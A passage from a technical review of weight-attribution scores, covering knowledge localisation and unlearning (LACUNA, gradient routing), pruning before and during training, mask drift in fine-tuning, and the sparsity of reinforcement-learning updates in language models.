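Comparing a score's choices with those of a second attribution method can't confirm that the score is right, because nobody knows whether the second method is right either. If a gradient score and an activation score pick 80% of the same weights, both may have found the weights that store the knowledge, or both may favour weights that receive large inputs on any text.

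Deleting the selected components gives some independent evidence about whether they store the knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies "concept vectors", groups of weights that seem to encode particular concepts, and finds that deleting them removes the associated knowledge. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. But deletion shows only that the model needs a vector to express the knowledge, and other parts of it may be stored elsewhere.

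### Planting knowledge in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid the circularity by deciding where the knowledge will go before the model learns it. They took two partly trained OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and taught them the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities, driver's licence numbers and other personal details of 1,200 invented people.

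They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the input embeddings, normalisation layers and last two blocks. Text about a person could update only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could update the whole model. Giving each group 1% or 2% of the weights left too little room to memorise the details reliably. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so an unlearning method should identify a known 15% of the eligible weights.

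To grade a method, Boglioni and colleagues measured how much it changed each weight. The localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct 15% changed more than a randomly chosen one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They calculated change in several ways, including whether the change reversed what the weight had learned, and scored each method by its best result.

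They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits feed-forward matrices in layers that earlier causal-tracing work identified, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, doesn't locate the knowledge. They also tested OracleGrad, which is given the correct mask and applies plain gradient difference within it. The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model. A match means that the model predicts the right piece of the answer.

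| Method | Localisation score | Match on forget set | Match on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The two methods that try to locate the knowledge scored exactly at chance, and SimNPO did barely better. The scores were almost the same for the other personal details and for the larger model. On the larger model, SimNPO reduced the match on forgotten email addresses to 9.8% but lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points. OracleGrad reduced the match to 1.6% and lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points.

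OracleGrad was allowed to change only the correct weights, so its high localisation score is expected. Its simple objective worked very well with the right mask, which is the more useful finding.

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's personal details and prompting it 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people. Models unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while those unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked many. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone and licence numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex.

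### What LACUNA leaves open

The experiment includes no runs that use OracleGrad's objective with a random mask of the same size or with no mask, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from the correct location and how much from the objective and its settings.

The test is also especially hard for methods that choose whole modules. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted knowledge evenly, so every eligible module contains about the same share of correct weights, and no choice of module can raise the score much. They also checked whether AlphaEdit and MemFlex were more precise within the modules those methods edited, and found they weren't. But real knowledge might be concentrated in certain modules, in which case choosing the right ones would help.

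A more basic limit is that planted knowledge may be stored more locally than knowledge a model learns normally. The forget and retain groups had separate weights by design, so OracleGrad could erase one without changing the other's weights. In an ordinary model, the same weights may help store both, in which case even a perfect score could not separate them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories very locally.

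### Fixing the location during training

Developers can use the same technique during training to make knowledge removable later. Gradient routing reserves a group of weights for a chosen subject and masks gradients so that labelled examples of the subject update only those weights. Deleting those weights after training should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

The usual alternative is to filter the subject out of the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that accurate labels are expensive at scale and that even a small amount of mislabelled text could teach a capable model something dangerous. It proposes an improved form of gradient routing called selective gradient masking.

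Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used this method on a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the chosen subject. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block. Training treated articles in three ways:

- Biology articles ran through the whole network but updated only the reserved weights.
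- For a random 10% of other articles, the reserved weights were set to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles updated every weight as usual.

Zeroing gradients is enough here because the aim is to stop biology articles from influencing the other weights. Those weights can still change for other reasons, and zeroing gradients doesn't reliably freeze a weight under AdamW.

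Wybitul and colleagues wanted to know whether knowledge is easier to remove when the model represents it separately from everything else. They trained six models, using selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, and did not delete the reserved weights. More masking made the models' internal signals for biology and other subjects more distinct, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

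They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about the reserved weights. For the same amount of biology forgotten, the model trained without masking lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most separated models did under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The masking may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the results are good evidence that shared structure makes unlearning more damaging, at least in small models.

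Another method, GRAM, produces a single model whose capabilities developers can switch on or off. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* describes an experiment in which one model was trained on all 48 topics in a set of stories. Different configurations of this model could approximate five separate models, each trained with three or four topics filtered out.

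Gradient routing requires developers to choose and label the subjects before training. It can't remove a phone number found in a finished model unless the developers had already routed that kind of data to reserved weights. Removing knowledge from a model trained in the ordinary way still requires either finding where it is stored after training or using methods such as SimNPO that don't try to locate it.

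## Pruning weights by score before and during training

Gradient routing deletes weights to remove knowledge from a model. More often, people prune a network to make it smaller or faster, so the score should identify weights the network can do without. Pruning the wrong weight does more harm than freezing the wrong weight, because pruning removes the weight's contribution to the output and freezing preserves it.

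With inputs of 2 and 0.5, the example neuron outputs 1.2. Freezing the large weight by mistake doesn't change this output, but pruning it immediately cuts the output to 0.2. Further training could bring the output back to 1.2 by raising the small weight to 0.6, but the neuron would then output −1.2 on the second example, with inputs −2 and 0.5, where it output 0.8 before pruning.

Pruning a network before training could reduce the computation needed both to train it and to run it. However, an untrained network has no useful output to damage, so the effect of pruning the wrong weights appears only after training, as lower accuracy.

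### SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow

SNIP (2019) scores each weight in an untrained network by multiplying it by its gradient on one batch of examples and taking the absolute value. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights in a single round.

GraSP (2020) tries to keep the gradient large after pruning, because a larger gradient lets the loss fall faster when training begins. With g as the gradient and H as the matrix of second derivatives, its score is:

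score = −weight × (H × g)

A positive score means that removing the weight should make the gradient larger, so GraSP removes the highest-scoring weights.

SynFlow (2020) scores weights without data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and adds up the network's outputs. Each weight's score is its value times the gradient of that sum with respect to that weight. SynFlow removes the lowest-scoring weights over 100 rounds and recomputes the scores each round, which helps it avoid emptying a whole layer and disconnecting the network.

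For the neuron's first example, SNIP scores the small weight 0.24 and the large weight 1.2. GraSP scores them −1.02 and −5.1, and SynFlow scores them 0.1 and 2.0. All three methods would remove the small weight.

In SNIP's published results, removing 97% of the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier, raised accuracy from 91.7% to 92.0%. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with an unpruned network that reached 93.6%, and SNIP lowered that to 92.1%. The original gain probably came from comparing SNIP with a poorly tuned unpruned network. GraSP's published lead over SNIP also shrank, from 6.1 points to 1.3, with 90% of the weights removed from ResNet-50, a larger image classifier.

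Frankle and colleagues then compared these methods with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, applied before or after training. The table lists the highest sparsity (share of weights removed) at which each approach still matched the unpruned network's accuracy.

| Network and images | Magnitude pruning after training | Best method before training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | No better than random |
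| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 59% (SNIP and SynFlow) |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 96.5% | 89.3% (SNIP) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 67.2% | No better than random |

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, pruning by score before training did better than random pruning before training, which reached 20% sparsity. Pruning by score also generally beat random pruning at higher sparsities, but it never matched pruning after training.

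### Shuffling the mask within each layer

Frankle and colleagues tested what the early scores had contributed by shuffling each mask within every layer and then training the network as usual. If a mask kept 300 of a layer's 1,000 weights, the shuffled mask also kept 300, but at random positions.

When the pruning masks were shuffled, accuracy stayed the same or improved for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning before training. This held on ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 across the sparsities tested, and in a smaller set of runs on ResNet-50. Magnitude pruning after training, however, preserved full accuracy on ResNet-20 up to 73.8% sparsity with the original mask, but only up to 49% with a shuffled one.

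So the early scores had mostly determined how many weights to keep in each layer, and which weights they kept made little difference. Shuffling might have hidden a real loss by reconnecting weights that the original mask had cut off from the output, but this effect was tiny, increasing the number of working weights by at most 0.26% at the highest sparsities in the table's middle column.

SynFlow sometimes did better with shuffled masks because its original masks removed many entire neurons. Once it prunes one of a neuron's connections, fewer paths run through the others, so their scores fall and SynFlow is more likely to prune them next. At 96.5% sparsity, it removed 69% of ResNet-18's neurons, and shuffling reduced that to 3.5%.

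Keeping the weights GraSP ranked worst gave the same accuracy as keeping those it ranked best. Reversing the ranking lowered accuracy for the other methods, so their scores contained some information, but choosing the right number of weights to keep in each layer made that information unnecessary.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. They also found that accuracy did not drop when they computed the scores on images with random labels and scrambled pixels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images.

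They then dropped the scores altogether, using a formula to set the share of weights kept in each layer and choosing those weights at random. For ResNets, the share kept in layer l of L is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), so with L = 4 the shares would be in the ratio 20 : 12 : 6 : 2. The output layer instead always keeps 30% of its weights. The table shows accuracy on ResNet-32 with 98% of the weights removed.

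| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 94.6% | 74.6% | 62.9% |
| SNIP | 87.9% | 48.0% | 32.1% |
| GraSP | 89.2% | 59.3% | 39.4% |
| Random weights, shares set by formula | 89.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% |

The random masks did about as well as GraSP on two datasets and better on the third, though GraSP led by 1.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet with VGG-19. Su and colleagues chose their formula after looking at the share of weights that existing methods kept in each layer, so the scores had at least helped them find a useful pattern.

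### Why the early masks survive shuffling

Singh and Liu (2021) proposed a partial explanation in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* They compared the distribution of surviving weight values in each layer before and after shuffling, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values must move to match another. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the average distance was 0.015 after shuffling, compared with 0.048 after replacing SNIP's mask with random pruning over the whole network. The pattern was similar for all four methods, and also held on a small digit-recognition network.

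Before training, a layer's weights are all random draws from the same distribution, and no position has a special role yet, so a shuffled mask plausibly leaves the network with similar weights to train. But random pruning over the whole network also changes how many weights each layer keeps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the distribution from the effect of these per-layer counts. Singh and Liu say that the similar distributions may not be a full explanation.

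The same scores become better at distinguishing between individual weights as training gives those weights specific roles. When Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while before pruning, accuracy improved for magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow, but only a little for GraSP. On ResNet-20, shuffling a magnitude mask began to reduce accuracy once the network had trained for about 5,000 steps, roughly 8% of a normal run.

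Good masks exist earlier than that. Lottery ticket rewinding takes the mask from a fully trained network and applies it to the weights from near the start of training. On ResNet-20, rewinding to step 1,000 gave an accuracy that magnitude pruning during training did not match until step 25,000. However, it is difficult to find such a mask without fully training the network first.

### Searching for the whole mask

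In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (December 2025), Arora and Teuscher attribute much of the problem to scoring weights one at a time. As the example neuron showed, removing several weights together can have a different effect from the sum of removing each alone, and this matters more as a method removes more weights. They report that, at high sparsity, masks from SNIP and GraSP often did worse than masks from plain magnitude pruning at preserving the quantities that SNIP and GraSP are designed to preserve.

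Concrete Ticket Search (CTS) gives every weight a probability of being kept. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent so that the pruned network's outputs stay close to the full network's. It then keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and trains them. The table shows results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 98.56% of the weights removed.

| Method | Accuracy | Total passes through the data |
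|---|---|---|
| GraSP | 62.6% | 160 |
| SNIP | 67.7% | 160 |
| SynFlow | 70.2% | 161 |
| CTS, short search | 79.0% | 180 |
| CTS, full search | 80.3% | 320 |
| Lottery ticket rewinding | 80.9% | 3,058 |

CTS had an advantage here because it pruned after 7.5 epochs of training, while the three score-based methods pruned before training. However, shuffling also lowered accuracy for a version of CTS that searched before training. Choosing specific weights in an untrained network therefore seems possible, at least when the method chooses them together.

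CTS works best at extreme sparsity. With 90% of ResNet-50's weights removed, it reached 66.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.3% for lottery ticket rewinding and 74.8% for the unpruned network. CTS also doesn't yet save training time, because the full search on ResNet-20 takes twice as many passes as ordinary training, and current software runs only slightly faster when the zeros are scattered among the weights.

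### Movement pruning and regrowing connections

Pruning during training can also use the way weights change. Movement pruning, which Sanh, Wolf and Rush introduced in 2020, scores weights while a pretrained language model is learning a new task:

score = −sum over training steps of (weight × gradient)

Movement pruning raises a weight's score when training moves the weight away from zero and lowers it when training moves the weight toward zero. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.5 is growing, so its score rises by 0.05 in one step. A weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 0.5 is shrinking, so its score falls by 1.0. Movement pruning would therefore favour the small weight, whereas magnitude pruning would keep the large one, whose size may only reflect its use in pretraining. Movement pruning improved on magnitude pruning mainly at high sparsity.

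Other methods can correct wrong choices about which connections to keep. They start with a sparse network, regularly remove some connections, usually those with the smallest weights in magnitude, and add the same number elsewhere. Some methods choose the new connections at random, while others choose those with the largest gradients. Weight times gradient can't be used to choose them, because a missing connection has a weight of zero and so always scores zero.

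Regrowing connections keeps the network sparse throughout, but training may take longer. Frankle and colleagues note that one such method had to train for five times the usual length to match the accuracy of pruning after training.

### Pruning language models

Research on finding sparse networks early in training has mostly used image classifiers. Arora and Teuscher say it is not yet known whether the advantages of CTS carry over to language tasks. Recent work on attribution-based pruning of language models has mostly focused on fully trained models.

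LRP-based pruning also began with trained networks. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) runs LRP on a trained classifier and removes the least relevant units in stages, with fine-tuning between stages if necessary. The paper presents relevance as a natural pruning score because LRP conserves it from layer to layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapts LRP to score the attention heads of a transformer.

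*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that gradient-based attributions can be noisy and too dependent on the particular input. Its method scores each attention head by switching it off and measuring how much the loss on the task rises. It then uses these scores to adjust the importance of individual weights and prunes the least important weights.

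*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested popular pruning methods on 24 datasets and found that performance depended heavily on the calibration set, the text used for scoring. The pruned models were also unexpectedly poor at judging sentiment.

Whether pruning works can even depend on which words in each calibration example the loss is measured on. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) used school mathematics problems to score attention heads by how much the loss rose when a head's output was replaced with its average. When the loss is measured on the final answer, the scores carry almost no information, because these models write out their reasoning first and that reasoning usually contains the answer. Predicting the answer again is then so easy that the loss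 is close to zero.

Mishra pruned about an eighth of the heads in two models with 1.5 billion weights each. Scoring heads on the final answer rather than the reasoning lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on one model and 32.2 on the other, and accuracy was lower in all five runs of each. Results on two 7-billion-weight models varied too much to show which scoring method was better. Pruning by weight magnitude did far worse than scoring on the reasoning, with accuracy of about 1% on the first 1.5-billion-weight model.

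Scores for very small units were unreliable. Mishra scored feed-forward neurons separately on two halves of the calibration data, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. Scoring single weights by removing them one at a time may also be unreliable, but other fine-grained scores, such as Wanda's, can still be useful.

### Testing a score by shuffling

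Shuffling a mask within each layer produces the layer-matched random mask recommended earlier, so the test works for any score that produces a mask. The drop in accuracy after shuffling measures how much the choice of individual weights contributed. If accuracy does not drop, a list of how many weights to keep in each layer could replace the score.

In *Fishers for Free?*, a trained VGG-13 with 75% of its weights removed reached 64.8% accuracy when the weights were chosen by Fisher score and 58.8% when they were chosen at random. Unless the random mask removed as many weights from each layer as the Fisher mask did, some of the 6-point gap may come from how many weights each layer lost rather than which ones. The same may be true of Mishra's results for attention heads, and shuffling the selected heads within each layer would help test this.

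The test also needs a high enough sparsity. At 49% sparsity, ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy with a shuffled magnitude mask, so testing only at that level would have led to the wrong conclusion that the choice of weights never mattered. When a mask selects weights to train instead of weights to keep, the shuffled mask also needs its own learning rate, like any other random mask.

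## When scores computed at the start go out of date

A static mask is computed once, from the weights as they are before training. Training then changes the weights, which can change their ranking. In the example neuron, weight times input gives the small weight a score of 0.2 and the large weight a score of 1.0. If training raises the small weight to 0.6, its score becomes 1.2 and it ranks first, but a mask from before training would still be based on the large weight ranking first.

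Lin and colleagues measured this drift while fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight LLaMA model. Their mask covers the 1% of weights with the largest running averages of squared gradients. The overlap between the initial mask and the current one (weights in both as a share of weights in either) was 78.3% a quarter of the way through training and 44.7% at the end. For two masks of equal size, the final overlap means that 38% of the original weights had dropped out, not more than half as they conclude.

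Some of the drift probably comes from the data, because the model trained on different kinds of tasks one after another. Masks for mathematics, code and logic overlapped by only 28% to 42%, so switching tasks could explain much of the turnover.

### Tracking circuits through fine-tuning

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked larger components during the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Each component is a whole matrix, with four for each attention head and two for each feed-forward block. To find a task's circuit, they applied activation patching to the connections between components and kept the connections with large effects on the output.

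They fine-tuned the models on five tasks, including arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun. The training also included OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to preserve the model's ability to answer them. They measured the circuit 20 times per epoch for ten epochs and calculated how far it had moved:

circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect now − effect at the start|

The circuits moved on every task, even when the model had answered every training example correctly beforehand. Attention usually moved more than the feed-forward blocks. On induction, where the model completes a repeated pattern, the distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for feed-forward (in the paper's units). On a set of factual questions, it was 1.20 for attention and 0.41 for feed-forward. On the pronoun task, however, attention moved slightly less than feed-forward, 0.89 compared with 0.95.

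The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Only 64 of Mistral-7B's roughly 4,000 components are feed-forward, and the paper describes no correction for the number of connections being summed. The measurements are also noisy. When Chen and colleagues extracted two arithmetic circuits using different samples of the same data, the rankings of the attention connections correlated at only 0.45, so some distance would appear even if the weights had not changed.

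### Located components against random ones

Chen and colleagues then tested the locate-then-update approach. They trained either the 800 components in the initial circuit or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward components, and froze the rest. On arithmetic, both runs were more accurate than full fine-tuning, but training the initial circuit had no substantial advantage over training the random components.

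Changing the number of components trained made little difference. Across nine sizes from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with located components and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones. Chen and colleagues report that location worked best at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but that meant training nearly 80% of all components.

Their explanation is that the initial circuit leaves out components that would have become important later, and freezing those components holds the model back. It's also possible that many sets of components would do equally well, as the random masks in earlier sections suggest. The same runs provide little evidence about retention, because their OpenBookQA scores were all close to chance. Every run across the nine sizes had an accuracy between 0.24 and 0.27, and guessing among the four options would give 0.25.

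### Unlearning facts and unlearning a skill

Many unlearning papers report that located components clearly beat random ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because those papers mostly remove facts. Facts depend more on feed-forward blocks, whose circuits change less, so a circuit located earlier stays fairly accurate. To test this, they made Mistral-7B forget either the biology questions in WMDP or the induction task. Forgetting in the table is one minus accuracy on the removed task.

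| Removed task | Components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| WMDP biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| WMDP biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

On biology, location improved forgetting by 0.020 and retention by 0.016 compared with random selection. On induction, the improvements were 0.003 and 0.008. This fits the explanation, but the differences are small, and the comparison covers only one set of facts and one skill. The paper calls the variation across five seeds narrow but doesn't give its size. The forgetting score on biology also has little room to improve, since a model that guessed on these four-option questions would score 0.75.

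### Using the circuit found after training

If an outdated circuit is the problem, a circuit from the end of training should work better. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by fine-tuning the whole model, finding the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and using it to choose which components to train. Accuracy improved substantially on arithmetic and OpenBookQA. This is their best evidence that the timing of the score matters, although it comes from one task. The method is impractical because, like lottery ticket rewinding, it requires a full training run to decide what to train.

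Chen and colleagues also looked for scores that predict how a circuit will change. When they located the initial arithmetic circuit with a gradient-based method, the circuit distance during training was 1.27, compared with 1.42 and 1.55 for two other methods. On the pronoun task, the distance was 3.27 for the gradient-based method and 4.66 and 3.69 for the other two. Two other gradient-based scores did similarly well on arithmetic, with 1.31 for WAGLE and 1.29 for DEPN, which was designed to find neurons that leak private information. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients partly predict the change because training follows them.

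That is reasonable, but a small distance shows only that the circuit moved less, not that the score predicted where it would go. The gradient-based circuit was slightly less accurate than the best alternative on arithmetic (0.73 against 0.74) and more accurate on pronouns (0.91 against 0.88). A more direct test would count how many of the chosen components belong to the circuit found after training.

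### Refreshing the mask

Lin and colleagues' method, Evolving Parameter Isolation (EPI), recomputes its mask every 500 steps. It freezes weights that have entered the top 1% and unfreezes those that have dropped out of it. The table gives average task scores out of 10. Normalising puts each layer's scores on a common scale.

| Method | LLaMA 3, 8 billion weights | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
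| Full fine-tuning | 7.32 | 7.78 |
| Static mask | 7.68 | 8.21 |
| Static mask, normalised | 7.82 | 8.36 |
| Refreshed mask | 7.83 | 8.35 |
| Refreshed mask, normalised (EPI) | 7.98 | 8.57 |

With normalisation in both cases, refreshing added 0.16 on LLaMA and 0.21 on Gemma. This is a little over half of EPI's lead over the plain static mask, and the rest came from normalisation. The standard deviation across three runs was at most 0.05 for the static mask and EPI, so the gain is probably not due to chance.

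Using a mask reduced forgetting more than refreshing it did. On LLaMA, tasks lost an average of 9.44% of their initial scores under full fine-tuning, 5.14% with the static mask and 4.66% with EPI's refreshed mask. These figures include a loss on the final chat data, which no later training could have overwritten, so they don't measure forgetting alone.

It is also unclear what EPI protects. Its running average of scores keeps 99% of its value at each step, so 500 steps after a change of task, less than 1% of the earlier average remains. The mask then mostly covers weights that are sensitive on the new task. This can still protect old tasks if the same weights matter to both, and Lin and colleagues found some evidence of this overlap. When they slightly changed a sample of weights, the damage to an old task had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the weights' current scores.

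The experiments did not include the control recommended earlier, a random mask redrawn on the same schedule, so some of the gain may come from redrawing the mask rather than from the scores. In Aguilar's 160-epoch runs, only one of four models showed a gap that refreshing the scores could close.

On LLaMA, EPI did best when it refreshed every 500 steps, scoring 7.98, compared with 7.92 at 100 steps, 7.95 at 1,000 and 7.89 at 2,000. Lin and colleagues suggest that very frequent refreshes make weights near the cutoff switch back and forth. EPI adds little computation, because updating the averages is simple arithmetic and the ranking happens only at each refresh. Its main overhead is the memory for the running scores, but it avoids the separate one-epoch training run on each task that the static mask needed.

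### Freezing in stages

*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) starts with every weight trainable and freezes groups of weights as their Fisher scores stabilize. The goal is to adapt a model to a new task, so stable scores are a sign that a group has finished learning.

Their method, FisherAdapTune, regularly makes a histogram of the Fisher scores in each group, on a logarithmic scale. It measures the difference between successive histograms with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when they are identical, and smooths the result over time. At longer intervals, it freezes every group whose distance is below a threshold:

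threshold = average distance over all groups + λ × standard deviation

If the average is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.04 and λ is −0.65, the method freezes groups with distances below 0.074.

A histogram shows how many weights have each score, but not which ones. If two weights with scores of 1 and 100 exchange scores, the histogram stays the same. The method could therefore freeze a group while importance is still shifting between its weights, the kind of change that makes a static mask go out of date.

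On VTAB-1k, FisherAdapTune averaged 61.62% accuracy, compared with 59.97% for full fine-tuning, 59.28% for LoRA and 57.12% for a FISH Mask covering 2% of the weights. It trained an average of 7.1 million of the model's 22 million weights at each step. The input layer and the classification layer usually stayed trainable longest.

The comparison with random freezing is less convincing than it looks. On eight of the tasks, FisherAdapTune averaged 82.65% and random freezing averaged 63.84%. But random freezing trained only 3.95 million weights on average, compared with 6.98 million for FisherAdapTune, even though Rostami and colleagues tried to match the budgets. It may also have frozen the new classification layer too early.

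Each training step took 1.14 times as long as in full fine-tuning when the method collected Fisher scores every two steps, and 1.06 times as long when it collected them every eight. Memory use fell by about a quarter once the method had frozen many groups, but the peak over the whole run was about the same as in full fine-tuning because every weight is trainable at the start.

### Dividing up the change in loss

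Another approach is to measure importance from what training actually does. Loss change allocation divides the change in loss at each step among the weights:

a weight's share = average gradient during the step × change in the weight

Suppose the example neuron takes one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Its gradients are 2.4 and 0.6, so the small weight moves by −0.24 and the large one by −0.06. The output falls from 1.2 to 0.69, and the loss from 0.72 to about 0.238. The gradients also fall, to 1.38 and 0.345, so their averages over the step are 1.89 and about 0.473. The small weight's share of the change in loss is 1.89 × −0.24 = −0.454, and the large weight's is −0.028. Together they account for the whole 0.482 fall in loss.

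Adding up each weight's shares of the change in loss over a training run shows where the learning happened. A frozen weight always gets zero, however much the output depends on it, so a low total does not mean that a weight is safe to prune. To find weights to freeze, one could compute the shares using the loss on an old task. Positive shares would then mark the weights whose movement caused forgetting. But these totals cover only past steps, so using them in a mask assumes that later training will resemble earlier training.

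### The subnetwork that reinforcement learning changes

Comparing a model's weights before and after training also shows where learning happened. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for published models trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards or preferences for a model's answers. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for ordinary fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread across almost all the matrices.

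The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, which put the unchanged share at 96.0% for one model. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share was 71.8%.

They then repeated two training runs from the start, training only the weights that had changed the first time. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 41.9% in one case and from 69.8% to 72.2% in the other. In these two cases, 94.0% and 90.5% of the final weights matched those from the full runs. Much of that agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights keep their starting values in both runs. If about 80% of the weights were frozen, as is typical of the published models, roughly half to two-thirds of the trained weights matched.

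The mask comes from a completed run, as does the circuit found after training, so this procedure saves no compute. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest finding the subnetwork with an algorithm that uses less compute and then reusing it, but they did not test this. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. A subnetwork from an earlier run would therefore be a useful but incomplete guide.

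### Whether the changes are really sparse

Rounding explains much of the apparent sparsity. Published models usually store weights in bf16, which erases small updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the cutoff at about 1/256 of the weight. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.04 needs about 50 steps in the same direction to reach that cutoff. Reinforcement learning tends to use low rates like this because higher ones make training unstable.

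Training software often keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small changes can build up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same after an update during training of a 30-billion-weight model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights fell steadily as two smaller models trained.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers the model already finds likely. Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the pretrained model's structure concentrates the larger changes in particular places and rounding hides the rest. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity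 disappeared. Both explanations can be partly right, since familiar answers may produce small updates that rounding hides.

### Choosing the subnetwork in advance

Zhu and colleagues also predicted some of the pattern from the initial weights. They approximate each weight matrix using only its strongest directions and call the positions with the largest values in that approximation principal weights. Reinforcement learning updates mostly fall outside these positions, while ordinary fine-tuning updates concentrate on them. Training only small weights outside the principal positions closely followed full reinforcement learning, and training only the principal weights did much worse. A mask that works for ordinary fine-tuning may therefore be a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

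However, reinforcement learning may not require predicting which weights will matter. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a random 1% of the weights in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They tried 20 random selections for each model, and nearly all matched or beat full training on mathematics or sorting tasks, although any two selections had almost no weights in common. Performance held up when they trained as few as 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

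The random masks needed a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred times the rate for full training, and their runs collapsed more often. The experiments were also short, at 100 to 150 steps. Still, they show that a model can learn the task by changing weights other than those reinforcement learning normally changes. Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a random subnetwork of the same size, so their results can't show that training their subnetwork works better than training a random one.

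## What happens when the score becomes the training objective

An attribution score can go out of date as a side effect of training, and it can also become unreliable when training optimizes it directly. If the loss penalizes the score, training may lower it by changing the behaviour, as intended, or by rearranging the weights without changing the behaviour. The risk depends on how training uses the score.

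### How much pressure each use puts on the score

Training with a static mask does not optimize the score, because the mask stays the same whatever happens during training. The same is true of elastic weight consolidation, even though its scores appear in the loss. The scores are fixed coefficients, so training can reduce the penalty only by moving the weights less.

When the mask is refreshed during training, updates can change the scores but aren't aimed at changing them, because the gradient treats the current mask as fixed. The scores can still drift a long way, and results for probes give an idea of how far. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while the model was trained by reinforcement learning on a coding reward. With probes refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell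 only to 0.792, so about half of the drop came from using an old probe.

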